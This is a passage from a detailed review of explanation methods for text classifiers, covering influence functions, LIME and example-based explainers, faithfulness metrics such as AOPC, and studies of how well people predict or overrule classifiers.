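For a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions, the influential training examples often had the same form as the question it was answering, such as "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" Rewording such questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%. In a small study, graduate students identified planted words more often when they saw training texts with highlighted words than when they saw only word highlights or only training texts.

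### Cost and instability

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for one text, even with two thirds of BERT's layers frozen. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report about five minutes per text using BERT's top five layers, less than 0.01 seconds using the last layer alone, and less than 0.0001 seconds using similarity.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 training texts that each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier. For sentiment, the average probability of the original label fell by 0.54 with similarity, which takes less compute, and by 0.53 with influence, against 0.02 when they removed random texts. For natural language inference, influence did better, with a fall of 0.41 against at most 0.31 for similarity.

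The formula is guaranteed to be accurate only if the model's training loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Neural networks rarely meet either condition, so researchers add a constant to the Hessian to make the calculation possible. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow image networks but often wrong for deep, wide networks. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a score for a neural network is better understood as how the network responds to extra weight on a text than as a prediction of what would happen if it were retrained without that text.

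Even retraining gives an uncertain answer, because two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. *LoRIF* (2026) removed just 50 texts, one at a time, from the training data of a small GPT-2 model. Repeating everything with 50 random starting points took 2,550 training runs.

Removing texts one at a time also misses the combined effect of similar texts. If either of two near-identical reviews is enough to teach the classifier a shortcut, removing only one changes nothing. For a small classifier, removing the whole suspected group is better. Someone with the Yelp data could remove the reviews that mention sausages, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random reviews.

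### Accuracy on large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes applying influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly. One test used Llama 2 7B, trained to assign sentences to five emotions. With three influence methods, the training text ranked most influential had the same emotion as the explained text at most 33% of the time, compared with 89% when training texts were ranked by similarity. However, the test favours similarity because it is based on the assumption that influential texts have the same label.

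Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how retrieved sentences affect the model. They asked a model with 8 billion parameters to complete facts, retrieved ten sentences for each fact, and trained the model for one more step on each sentence. BM25, a word-matching search, found sentences that stated the fact more often than the influence method did. But sentences chosen by influence raised the probability of the answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25 and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. This is good evidence that relevance and influence differ, although an extra step after training may not reproduce a sentence's effect during training.

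Estimates can be much better when the whole training run can be retraced. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the random choices in training and calculated how each text's weight affected the final model through every step. When they removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, their predictions of the model's loss correlated at 0.97 with the actual loss after retraining. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. The approach requires control of the training run and is hard to scale when many texts need explanations.

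Comparisons on practical tasks are less encouraging. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found no method that was best on every task. The methods were substantially less accurate at finding unsafe training examples when the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one cause of such failures. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC, a common way to approximate the Hessian, found 70% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, and 45% when 50 did. Each document matters less when 49 others teach the same fact, but all 50 should still outrank unrelated ones.

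The factor 1 − p was part of the problem, because it gives almost no weight to the words the model has learned best, including those that state the fact. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes what little they still contribute. Removing the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or word-pieces) raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate retraining test with real facts, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% when the ranking used both changes and by 30% when it used neither.

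In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that expressed a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things that the fact connects.

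Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences from a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things, such as Paris without France. Frequent mentions of Paris can make a model more likely to give it as an answer, so these sentences can be relevant even though a reader might dismiss them as errors. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the rankings would change with another random start.

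## Which form does better in automatic tests?

Automatic tests score an explanation by querying the classifier again, so they need no human judges. In the main comparison between LIME and the generator-based explainers, XPROAX and XPROB usually did best, often by a wide margin. But the tests score lists of words rather than the example sentences, and they allow some methods to make edits that LIME can't, so the results don't show that examples are better than highlights.

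### The measures

Cai and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024, after a similar one in 2023. Two of their measures check how well the surrogate imitates the classifier on the neighbourhood. If f(z) is the classifier's probability for a text z, g(z) is the surrogate's estimate of it, and f̄ is the average of f over the neighbourhood, then

fidelity = share of neighbourhood texts on which g and f give the same label

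R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every probability and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Fidelity is a looser test because it compares only labels. For "not good", LIME's linear formula gives the same label as the classifier on all three non-empty texts (the empty text is a tie), but its R² is only 0.63.

The other two measures come from the editing test described earlier, which masks supporting words and inserts opposing ones. It ignores words with scores between −0.1 and 0.1. If x is the original text, x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text after i edits, and there are l edits in all, then

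confidence drop = f(x) − f(x⁽ˡ⁾)

AOPC = (1/l) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ], summed over i from 1 to l

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The test starts with the word that has the largest score, so AOPC is higher when the words that most affect the prediction are ranked first. Suppose two edits lower a probability from 0.90 to 0.30 and then to 0.20. The total drop is 0.70 and the AOPC is 0.65. If the weaker edit comes first, lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.20, the total drop is still 0.70, but the AOPC is 0.40.

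### Results on Amazon titles

These are the averages for a BERT classifier that labelled 85% of the test titles correctly:

| Method | R² | Fidelity | Confidence drop | AOPC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.867 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.16 |
| XSPELLS | not applicable | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.082 | 11.9 |
| ABELE | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.358 | 0.316 | 364 |
| XPROAX | 0.878 | 0.937 | 0.583 | 0.484 | 9.0 |
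| XPROB | 0.828 | 0.929 | 0.584 | 0.482 | 1.0 |

LIME is the fastest by far. ABELE takes six minutes per title because its genetic algorithm constantly queries the classifier. Most of LIME's running time also goes to queries, so a slower classifier would shrink its lead over XPROB.

LIME does better on the Yelp network that labelled the dessert review, but its AOPC of 0.594 is still below XPROAX's 0.623 and XPROB's 0.658. In the 2023 test on the same network, Cai and colleagues measured only 0.574 for XPROB, which put it behind LIME.

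LIME's AOPC on that network is also higher than its confidence drop of 0.506. An average of successive drops can exceed the final drop if later edits restore some of the confidence, or if the average leaves out texts in which no word passed the 0.1 threshold.

### Perfect fidelity from a deep tree

XSPELLS has the best fidelity in the table and the worst results on both editing tests. Its surrogate is a decision tree, which can keep splitting the points until every leaf holds only one label. Cai and colleagues recognise that this explains the perfect fidelity score. The tree would score 1.000 even with random labels, provided no two identical points had different labels. Testing whether it had learned anything about the classifier would require texts it was not fitted to.

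Word scores can also be guaranteed to pass a test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Some methods, such as SHAP, are built so that their scores always do.

Fidelity scores are hard to compare, even between linear surrogates, because each surrogate is scored on its own neighbourhood. XPROAX's neighbourhood is meant to contain equal numbers of texts with each label, so a surrogate that always predicted the same label would score about 0.50. LIME doesn't balance the labels of its fragments. If 85% of them kept the original label, a surrogate that always predicted that label would score 0.85, almost as high as LIME's 0.867.

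### More edits, larger drops

With LIME, the test can only mask or repeat words already in the text. For a positive title, it might mask "excellent". With XPROB, it might mask "excellent" and also insert "ridiculous", which would probably lower the classifier's confidence more, even if both methods had given "excellent" the same score.

Cai and colleagues admit that XPROAX and XPROB benefit from this. They argue that new words help only if they suit the text, since XSPELLS and ABELE can also supply new words and neither clearly beats LIME. This is good evidence that XPROAX chooses words better than ABELE, but LIME is still at a disadvantage.

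The 2023 results include the average drop per edit, which gives some idea of how large the handicap is:

| Classifier | LIME, total drop | XPROAX, total drop | LIME, per edit | XPROAX, per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.204 | 0.503 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| Amazon, neural network | 0.343 | 0.567 | 0.225 | 0.239 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.370 | 0.751 | 0.301 | 0.377 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.506 | 0.827 | 0.410 | 0.320 |

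On the Amazon network, XPROAX's total drop is 65% larger than LIME's, but its drop per edit is only 6% larger. On the Yelp network, LIME has the larger drop per edit. Cai and colleagues caution that drop per edit favours methods that make few edits, because the total drop cannot exceed 1 and the first edit may account for most of it. LIME makes fewer edits than XPROAX, so drop per edit favours LIME and total drop favours XPROAX.

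The threshold of 0.1 may also distort the results, because a method with generally small scores gets fewer edits. XSPELLS provides only word frequencies, and those printed for the dessert review are all below 0.1. If the test applied the same threshold to them, it would make no edits and record a drop of zero.

A fairer test would evaluate highlights and extrinsic words separately. For highlights, it would delete the same number of words for every method and insert none. For extrinsic words, it would insert one word per method at the same place and include a control that uses no explanation, such as adding "terrible" to every positive text. An extrinsic word that lowered confidence no more than "terrible" did would be weak evidence that the explainer had found something specific to that text.

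A test could evaluate all the surrogates on the same new texts, such as small edits written by people, with equal numbers of each label. LIME would do badly whenever an edit added a word, because its formula has no coefficient for words outside the original text. That result would be fair, since LIME doesn't help a reader who wants to know about such edits.

### The template test

A low score for "bland" had led Cai and colleagues to suspect that LIME's scores were inconsistent between predictions. To test stability, they combined 20 adjectives with 10 nouns and put each of the 200 pairs into five templates:

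- "bland dessert"
- "very bland dessert"
- "the dessert is bland"
- "a very bland dessert"
- "this is a very bland dessert"

The Yelp network's output hardly changed between the five versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.005. A stable explainer should then give the adjective about the same score in all five. The table from Cai and colleagues shows the average size of the scores and how much they varied within a set of five:

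| Measure | XPROB | LIME | XPROAX | ABELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective: average score | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.139 |
| Adjective: standard deviation | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.148 | 0.062 |
| Noun: average score | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| Noun: standard deviation | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.054 |

LIME's adjective scores varied by about a quarter of their average, compared with a third for XPROAX and 15% for XPROB. ABELE had the smallest absolute deviation, but its scores were so small that its relative deviation was the largest. These results give little support to the suspicion about LIME, at least in comparison with XPROAX.

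Some variation in a word's score may even be correct. The network can give "bland dessert" and "this is a very bland dessert" the same probability, although deleting "bland" has a different effect in each. An explainer that gave every adjective a score of 0.5 without querying the classifier would pass this test perfectly.

### A nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a reader

None of these tests uses the factual and counterfactual examples. Lampridis and colleagues tested the examples from XSPELLS by replacing the human reader with a simple program, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. The program takes a few labelled factual and counterfactual examples, finds the one whose TF-IDF values are closest to those of the explained text, and predicts that example's label. The examples count as useful if this prediction matches the black box's.

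XSPELLS clearly beat a baseline that used random training texts, especially when the program received only one or two examples of each kind. But this baseline is weak, because XSPELLS selects texts that are close to the one being explained. The closest training texts with each label would be a stronger baseline.

The test also rewards the wrong examples. In Cai and colleagues' output for the dessert review, one of XSPELLS's factual examples is the review itself. The program would find it at distance zero and predict correctly, although the example is useless to a reader. Now suppose the program receives two of XPROAX's examples, "the sausage were very good." (negative) and "the desserts were very good." (positive). The positive one shares more words with the review, so the program would predict the wrong label. The test therefore penalises this example for being close to the review, which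 is what makes it informative.

The program also predicts only the explained text's label, which a reader already knows. Lampridis and colleagues present the test as an indirect substitute for a study with people, which they say is still needed.

### Do automatic scores match people's performance?

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) checked deletion tests against how well people could guess a classifier's output. The classifiers labelled film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. Nguyen's AOPC measure covers the first ten deletions and no insertions. A second measure, the switching point, is the share of words that must be deleted before the label changes.

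With 5,000 altered copies, LIME scored almost as well as simpler methods. For a neural network trained on film reviews, its AOPC was 0.2425, compared with 0.2440 for deleting each word in turn, 0.2439 for the gradient and 0.0083 for random words. With only 500 copies, LIME's AOPC was 0.2125.

Crowdworkers then saw texts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the neural network's label, even where it was wrong. They made 15,300 guesses in total. Nguyen correlated the share of correct guesses for each explanation with its AOPC:

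| Classifier's decision | Films | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| True negative | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| False positive | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| False negative | 0.37 | 0.34 |

For films, the correlations are highest where the classifier was wrong, because people can't guess correctly just by reading the review. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but several are weak, and one significant correlation has the wrong sign. A regression for films that used AOPC, the classifier's confidence and the type of decision explained only 13% of the variation in correct guesses.

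The automatic measure and people's guesses can disagree, as one newsgroup post shows. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "question", all more common in the Christian newsgroup. Deleting a few words changed the label, so the explanation was good by the automatic measure. But the post was clearly from the atheism group, so the workers wrongly guessed that the classifier would label it atheism.

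Deletion tests detect large differences in quality. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones, AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and workers' correct guesses on true positives fell from 94% to 74%. These tests are less useful for choosing between good methods. LIME with 5,000 copies, single deletions and gradients had almost the same AOPC on film reviews, and workers guessed correctly 85% to 87% of the time with each.

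Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared word scores with if-then rules on film reviews. They tested the word scores by changing random groups of words S and calculating

faithfulness = correlation between the sum of the scores in S and the change in the classifier's output

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the correlation was 0.91 for LIME and 0.78 for SHAP. Anchors was measured differently, by how often its rules were correct (63%) and what share of reviews they covered (11%), so these figures can't be compared with the correlations.

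One study concludes that word-based explanations have higher fidelity than rules. Its most direct evidence comes from models trained to imitate the whole classifier. Logistic regression, which assigns weights to words, reproduced at least 99% of the classifier's labels, while a decision tree, which gives rules, reproduced 76% to 88%. But the classifier was linear, so another linear model could copy it almost exactly. The result may not hold for a neural network.

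Their user study with 42 people produced a different ranking. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and they answered fastest with Anchors. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction was 3.04 for the logistic regression's words, 2.96 for the decision tree, 2.62 for Anchors and 2.55 for LIME. Of 39 people, 27 said they trusted the logistic regression's explanation most, and two chose LIME's.

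LIME's explanations had a high faithfulness correlation but the lowest satisfaction. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the global explanations contained words that fit common sense better. If so, the difference in satisfaction reflects plausibility. Participants judged the reviews and did not predict the classifier's output, so faster answers don't show that they understood the classifier. The study included no example-based explanations.

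### Problems with AOPC

AOPC is still in use. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) applies it to Amazon and Yelp classifiers, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies it to large language models. But results are rarely comparable across papers because the definition varies. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses log probabilities, so a fall in probability from 0.10 to 0.05 counts about as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.50.

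The score also depends on the classifier, even when the explanation is perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. The first model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the inputs in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs. Among real classifiers tested on short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the former but poor for the latter.

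They propose a correction:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits come from deleting the words in different orders. A five-word review has only 120 possible orders and 32 distinct fragments, so checking them all is easy. Longer texts need an approximate search, which took about a minute for 100 words with BERT on a powerful graphics card.

Normalising often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods for a single classifier. Cai and colleagues compared methods on one classifier at a time, so this problem alone would not overturn their rankings. But normalising assumes that every method chooses from the same edits. When XPROB can add words and LIME can't, the highest possible score also differs between the methods.

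The way a test removes words also affects its results. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) warns that deleting words outright can produce inputs unlike the training data, the same objection that Cai and colleagues make to LIME's fragments. It therefore also uses "soft" tests, which blank out random parts of each word's numerical representation in proportion to the word's score. These tests can also compare methods unfairly, because methods with different distributions of scores remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected loss of information. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026), which studies images, treats all such scores as complementary evidence because they depend on the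 replacement values and the order of removal.

Even with these details settled, two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for several common measures, including

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the highlighted words), where lower is better

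comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words), where higher is better

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or both "no" and "complaints", and 0 otherwise. The review is "not bad, no complaints".

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| "not", "no" | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

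"Not bad" is enough to produce the positive label, but the label stays positive when the phrase is deleted. Deleting "not" and "no" breaks both phrases and changes the label, although those two words alone would not produce the positive label. Either measure can be appropriate, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is supposed to claim and must be justified for each use. Sufficiency suits a reader who wants to know which words were enough for the label, and comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know which words the label depended on.

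## Do people predict a model better from highlights or from examples?

The evidence so far does not clearly favour highlights or examples, at least for text, partly because studies measure different things. One might measure how well people who have seen explanations of the Yelp network predict its label for "the desserts were fine." Another might test how well people who run a hotel site can use a classifier's label and explanation to decide whether a review is fake. A third might test whether moderators notice that a hate-speech filter has misjudged a comment and overrule it.

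Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. A person who always accepts an accurate classifier's label will catch many fake reviews without understanding the classifier, but will never overrule it. Predicting a classifier's output is mainly a test of understanding, since anyone with access could run the classifier instead. *Would this change your answer?* makes the same point about language models that predict their own answers.

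### Predicting a film-review classifier

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks, and collected 2,166 predictions. About half were for a network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The rest were for a network that used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

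Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with a different kind and the other type of data:

- LIME gave the scores of five words or table entries.
- Anchors gave a set of words or entries that usually keeps the label the same.
- Decision Boundary gave a counterfactual example, with the network's score after each change that led to it.
- Prototype gave the most similar of a set of learned reference cases, with up to six words or entries that mattered to the match.
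- Composite combined the other four.

In forward simulation, students studied 16 inputs with the network's labels and predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its true label and the network's label. They predicted the network's label for an edited version of that input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, which meant a student who only judged whether each review was positive would do no better than chance.

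The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The last two columns combine texts and tables, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Texts | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
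| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

LIME's change on text has a 95% interval from about −8.6 to +10.6 points, so LIME may have helped people quite a bit, hurt them or made no difference. Decision Boundary, the condition closest to the counterfactual examples of XPROAX, has an even wider interval. With 20 changes in the table, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

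Prototypes gave the best result for examples, 9.53 points, but this doesn't show that examples beat highlights. Their lead over LIME in counterfactual simulation is 4.3 points, with an interval of roughly 14 points either way. Prototype explanations also list important words, so they are not purely examples. And they belong to a different network, which gives each input the label of its closest prototype, so students who saw the prototype saw part of the decision rule. Adding similar texts to the explanation of an ordinary classifier might not help as much.

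One test item shows how both forms can fail. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." positive, and students had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The answer was negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations. LIME had given five words tiny scores, all below 0.04 in size, which gave no hint that changing three of them would flip the label. Decision Boundary offered "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." That flip was real, but students couldn't tell whether "teary" would act like "sappy". (The edits came from an algorithm, and no reviewer would write most of them.)

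Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. On text, LIME got the highest average, 4.78, and Decision Boundary the lowest, 3.85. But Hase and Bansal detected no link between higher ratings and better predictions. For text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link is still possible, but these results give little support for choosing an explanation by asking people which they like.

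### When the explanation is beside the answer

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) reports much higher accuracy. Its classifier also compares each text with learned prototypes, and shows each prototype to the reader as a nearby training text. Three crowdworkers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The workers saw an explanation of the same decision they had to predict.

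| Explanation shown | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient method) | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Five closest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

On film reviews, prototypes beat LIME by the equivalent of four answers in 150, which could easily be chance. Beating the random baseline also proves little, because random prototypes drew people away from the right answer. The best version of the classifier was right on 97% of film-review sentences, so a worker who ignored the explanation and just read the sentence would match it most of the time, yet workers shown random prototypes scored only 42.3%.

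The classifier also decides by similarity to prototypes, so the closest ones usually come from the class it chose. Someone who sees five enthusiastic reviews next to the text can easily guess that the classifier labeled it positive. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal's forward simulation tested people on different inputs from the ones they had seen explained.

### Editing reviews to lower the classifier's confidence

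People may know a few things that affect a classifier but still be unable to predict its label. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) uses a task designed to detect this partial knowledge. Its 1,600 genuine and fake Chicago hotel reviews are the same ones used by Qu and colleagues, whose eight participants found the highlights confusing. The classifiers were a logistic regression (87.8% accurate) and BERT (89.8%), while people are about 60% accurate at telling genuine reviews from fake ones.

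Each of 173 crowdworkers guessed a classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for instance, but could not alter the guest's opinion of the hotel. The classifier's output updated as they typed. Most groups saw highlights after each guess on the 20 practice reviews, but no group saw them on the 10 test reviews, which alternated with the practice ones.

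Two groups saw highlights based on the coefficients of a simpler, linear model. Arora and colleagues trained this model to imitate BERT's labels on 13,700 additional hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of the two groups also saw 40 global cue words, the 20 with the largest coefficients for each label.

| Classifier and aid | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in practice | Labels flipped in test | Confidence drop in practice | Confidence drop in test |
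|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no aid | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its own coefficients | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, no aid | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
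| BERT, the same highlights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No aid significantly improved the guesses, even for logistic regression, where the highlights are the model's exact weights. In the editing task, LIME gave no benefit in either phase. Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were visible, but not after they were removed.

Cue words had a lasting effect. After adjusting for which reviews people saw, Arora and colleagues estimate that the group shown cue words flipped a share of test labels 18.7 percentage points higher than the group with no aid did (interval 10.8 to 26.6). For the group shown the linear model's highlights without the list of cue words, the estimated difference is 7.3 points, and the interval just includes zero.

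LIME failed even though people paid attention to its highlights. When people with LIME first substituted a word, they chose one from the top fifth of the highlighted words 67% of the time. But editing words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words that integrated gradients or the linear model highlighted.

A fixed list may also be easier to learn than highlights that change with every review. It gives people words to add, as XPROAX's extrinsic words do, although the list describes the classifier as a whole. About 18% of insertions in the test phase contained a cue word. Arora and colleagues did not test the list without highlights, and they did not test example-based explanations.

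Everyone in the study could query the classifier freely, and people tried about 7.5 edits per review. Those with no aid still flipped only 12.4% of BERT's test labels. Most people did not find the edits that would change the label, because they were under time pressure and had no idea what to try.

### Tests from 2026

Recent work has moved towards explanations in ordinary prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people GPT-4's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to seven altered versions of each. One kind of alteration turns "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. People predicted better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

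Word scores were little help in a related test that used a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes the test, which used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw how one of three small open models answered one question in a pair, then predicted that model's answer to the other. Telling GPT-5-mini which word had the highest attribution score changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, depending on the small model. Naming the highest-scoring sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points, and showing the small model's step-by-step reasoning added 18.4 to 24.0.

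Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other models by 18.2 points on average. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from help with the passage itself rather than from information about Llama. A sentence can help in the same way, while a single word out of context gives a predictor almost no information. A person who sees the word highlighted in the full text may get more from it than GPT-5-mini did.

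In *User-Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code-Mixed Hindi–English*, Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) asked ten participants to predict a misogyny classifier's labels for posts that mix Hindi and English, answer what-if questions, and mark the words that justified their predictions. Of the three explanation methods compared, integrated gradients gave more consistent and plausible explanations. The study is a useful pilot in a neglected setting, but ten people are too few to rank the methods. The more plausible explanations also may not have helped participants predict the labels better.

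Newer studies of counterfactual texts have mostly asked participants for opinions. Wang and colleagues' *iFlip* study asked raters whether each counterfactual gave enough information to support its new label. A fluent business story would score well on that question even if it shared almost nothing with the sports story it replaced. The alterfactual study measured performance, but its participants saw summary rates rather than altered texts.

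### Spotting fake reviews with the classifier's help

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to detect fake reviews themselves. They used the Chicago hotel reviews again, with a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews.

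Some workers saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, either in one colour or as a heatmap with darker shades for larger weights. Neither version showed which label a word supported. Others saw two training reviews similar to the one in question, one genuine and one fake. Workers saw these aids either alone or with the classifier's label.

| What workers saw with the review | Correct judgements |
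|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Two examples | slightly higher, not significant |
| Highlights in one colour | slightly higher, significant |
| Heatmap | slightly higher, significant |
| Classifier's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two examples | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87.0% |

Heatmaps seem to work better than examples here, although without the label the difference was not significant (p = 0.069). Workers who saw only examples also took the longest, averaging 14.4 minutes.

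The gain from adding a heatmap to the label came almost entirely from greater obedience. Workers with the label and heatmap followed the label 78.7% of the time. Suppose they did so equally often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy would then be

0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 0.712

which is only 1.3 points below the 72.5% they achieved. Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that coloured random words, and workers followed the label 73.4% of the time. By the same calculation, meaningless colours would give an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 61.9% for the label alone. Even telling workers that the classifier was 50% accurate made them follow it more than telling them nothing.

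Lai and Tan compared how often workers followed correct and incorrect labels in five conditions that showed a label. Workers followed correct labels more often in all five, but the difference was significant in only two, one of which used a random heatmap. Higher accuracy on this task, like the faster answers in the study by Cesarini and colleagues, is therefore not evidence that people understood the classifier or could tell when it was wrong.

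### Overruling a wrong prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people decide to reject a classifier's answer. The study had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half guessed which of five professions a person had from an online biography, and the other half guessed from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The classifiers were random forests.

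Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged them again with the forest's prediction, eight with LIME and eight with examples, while thinking aloud. The examples were the two most similar training cases, each with the forest's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included many cases the forest got wrong, so it was right on only 10 of the 16.

| Aid | Biographies | Income |
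|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Prediction and LIME | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| Prediction and examples | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| (Forest alone) | 62.5% | 62.5% |

For biographies, examples led LIME by 74 correct decisions to 67, out of 104 each. The breakdown shows where the difference arose:

| Forest's prediction | Participant's answer alone | Correct with LIME | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
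| Wrong | Right | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |
| Right | Right | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |

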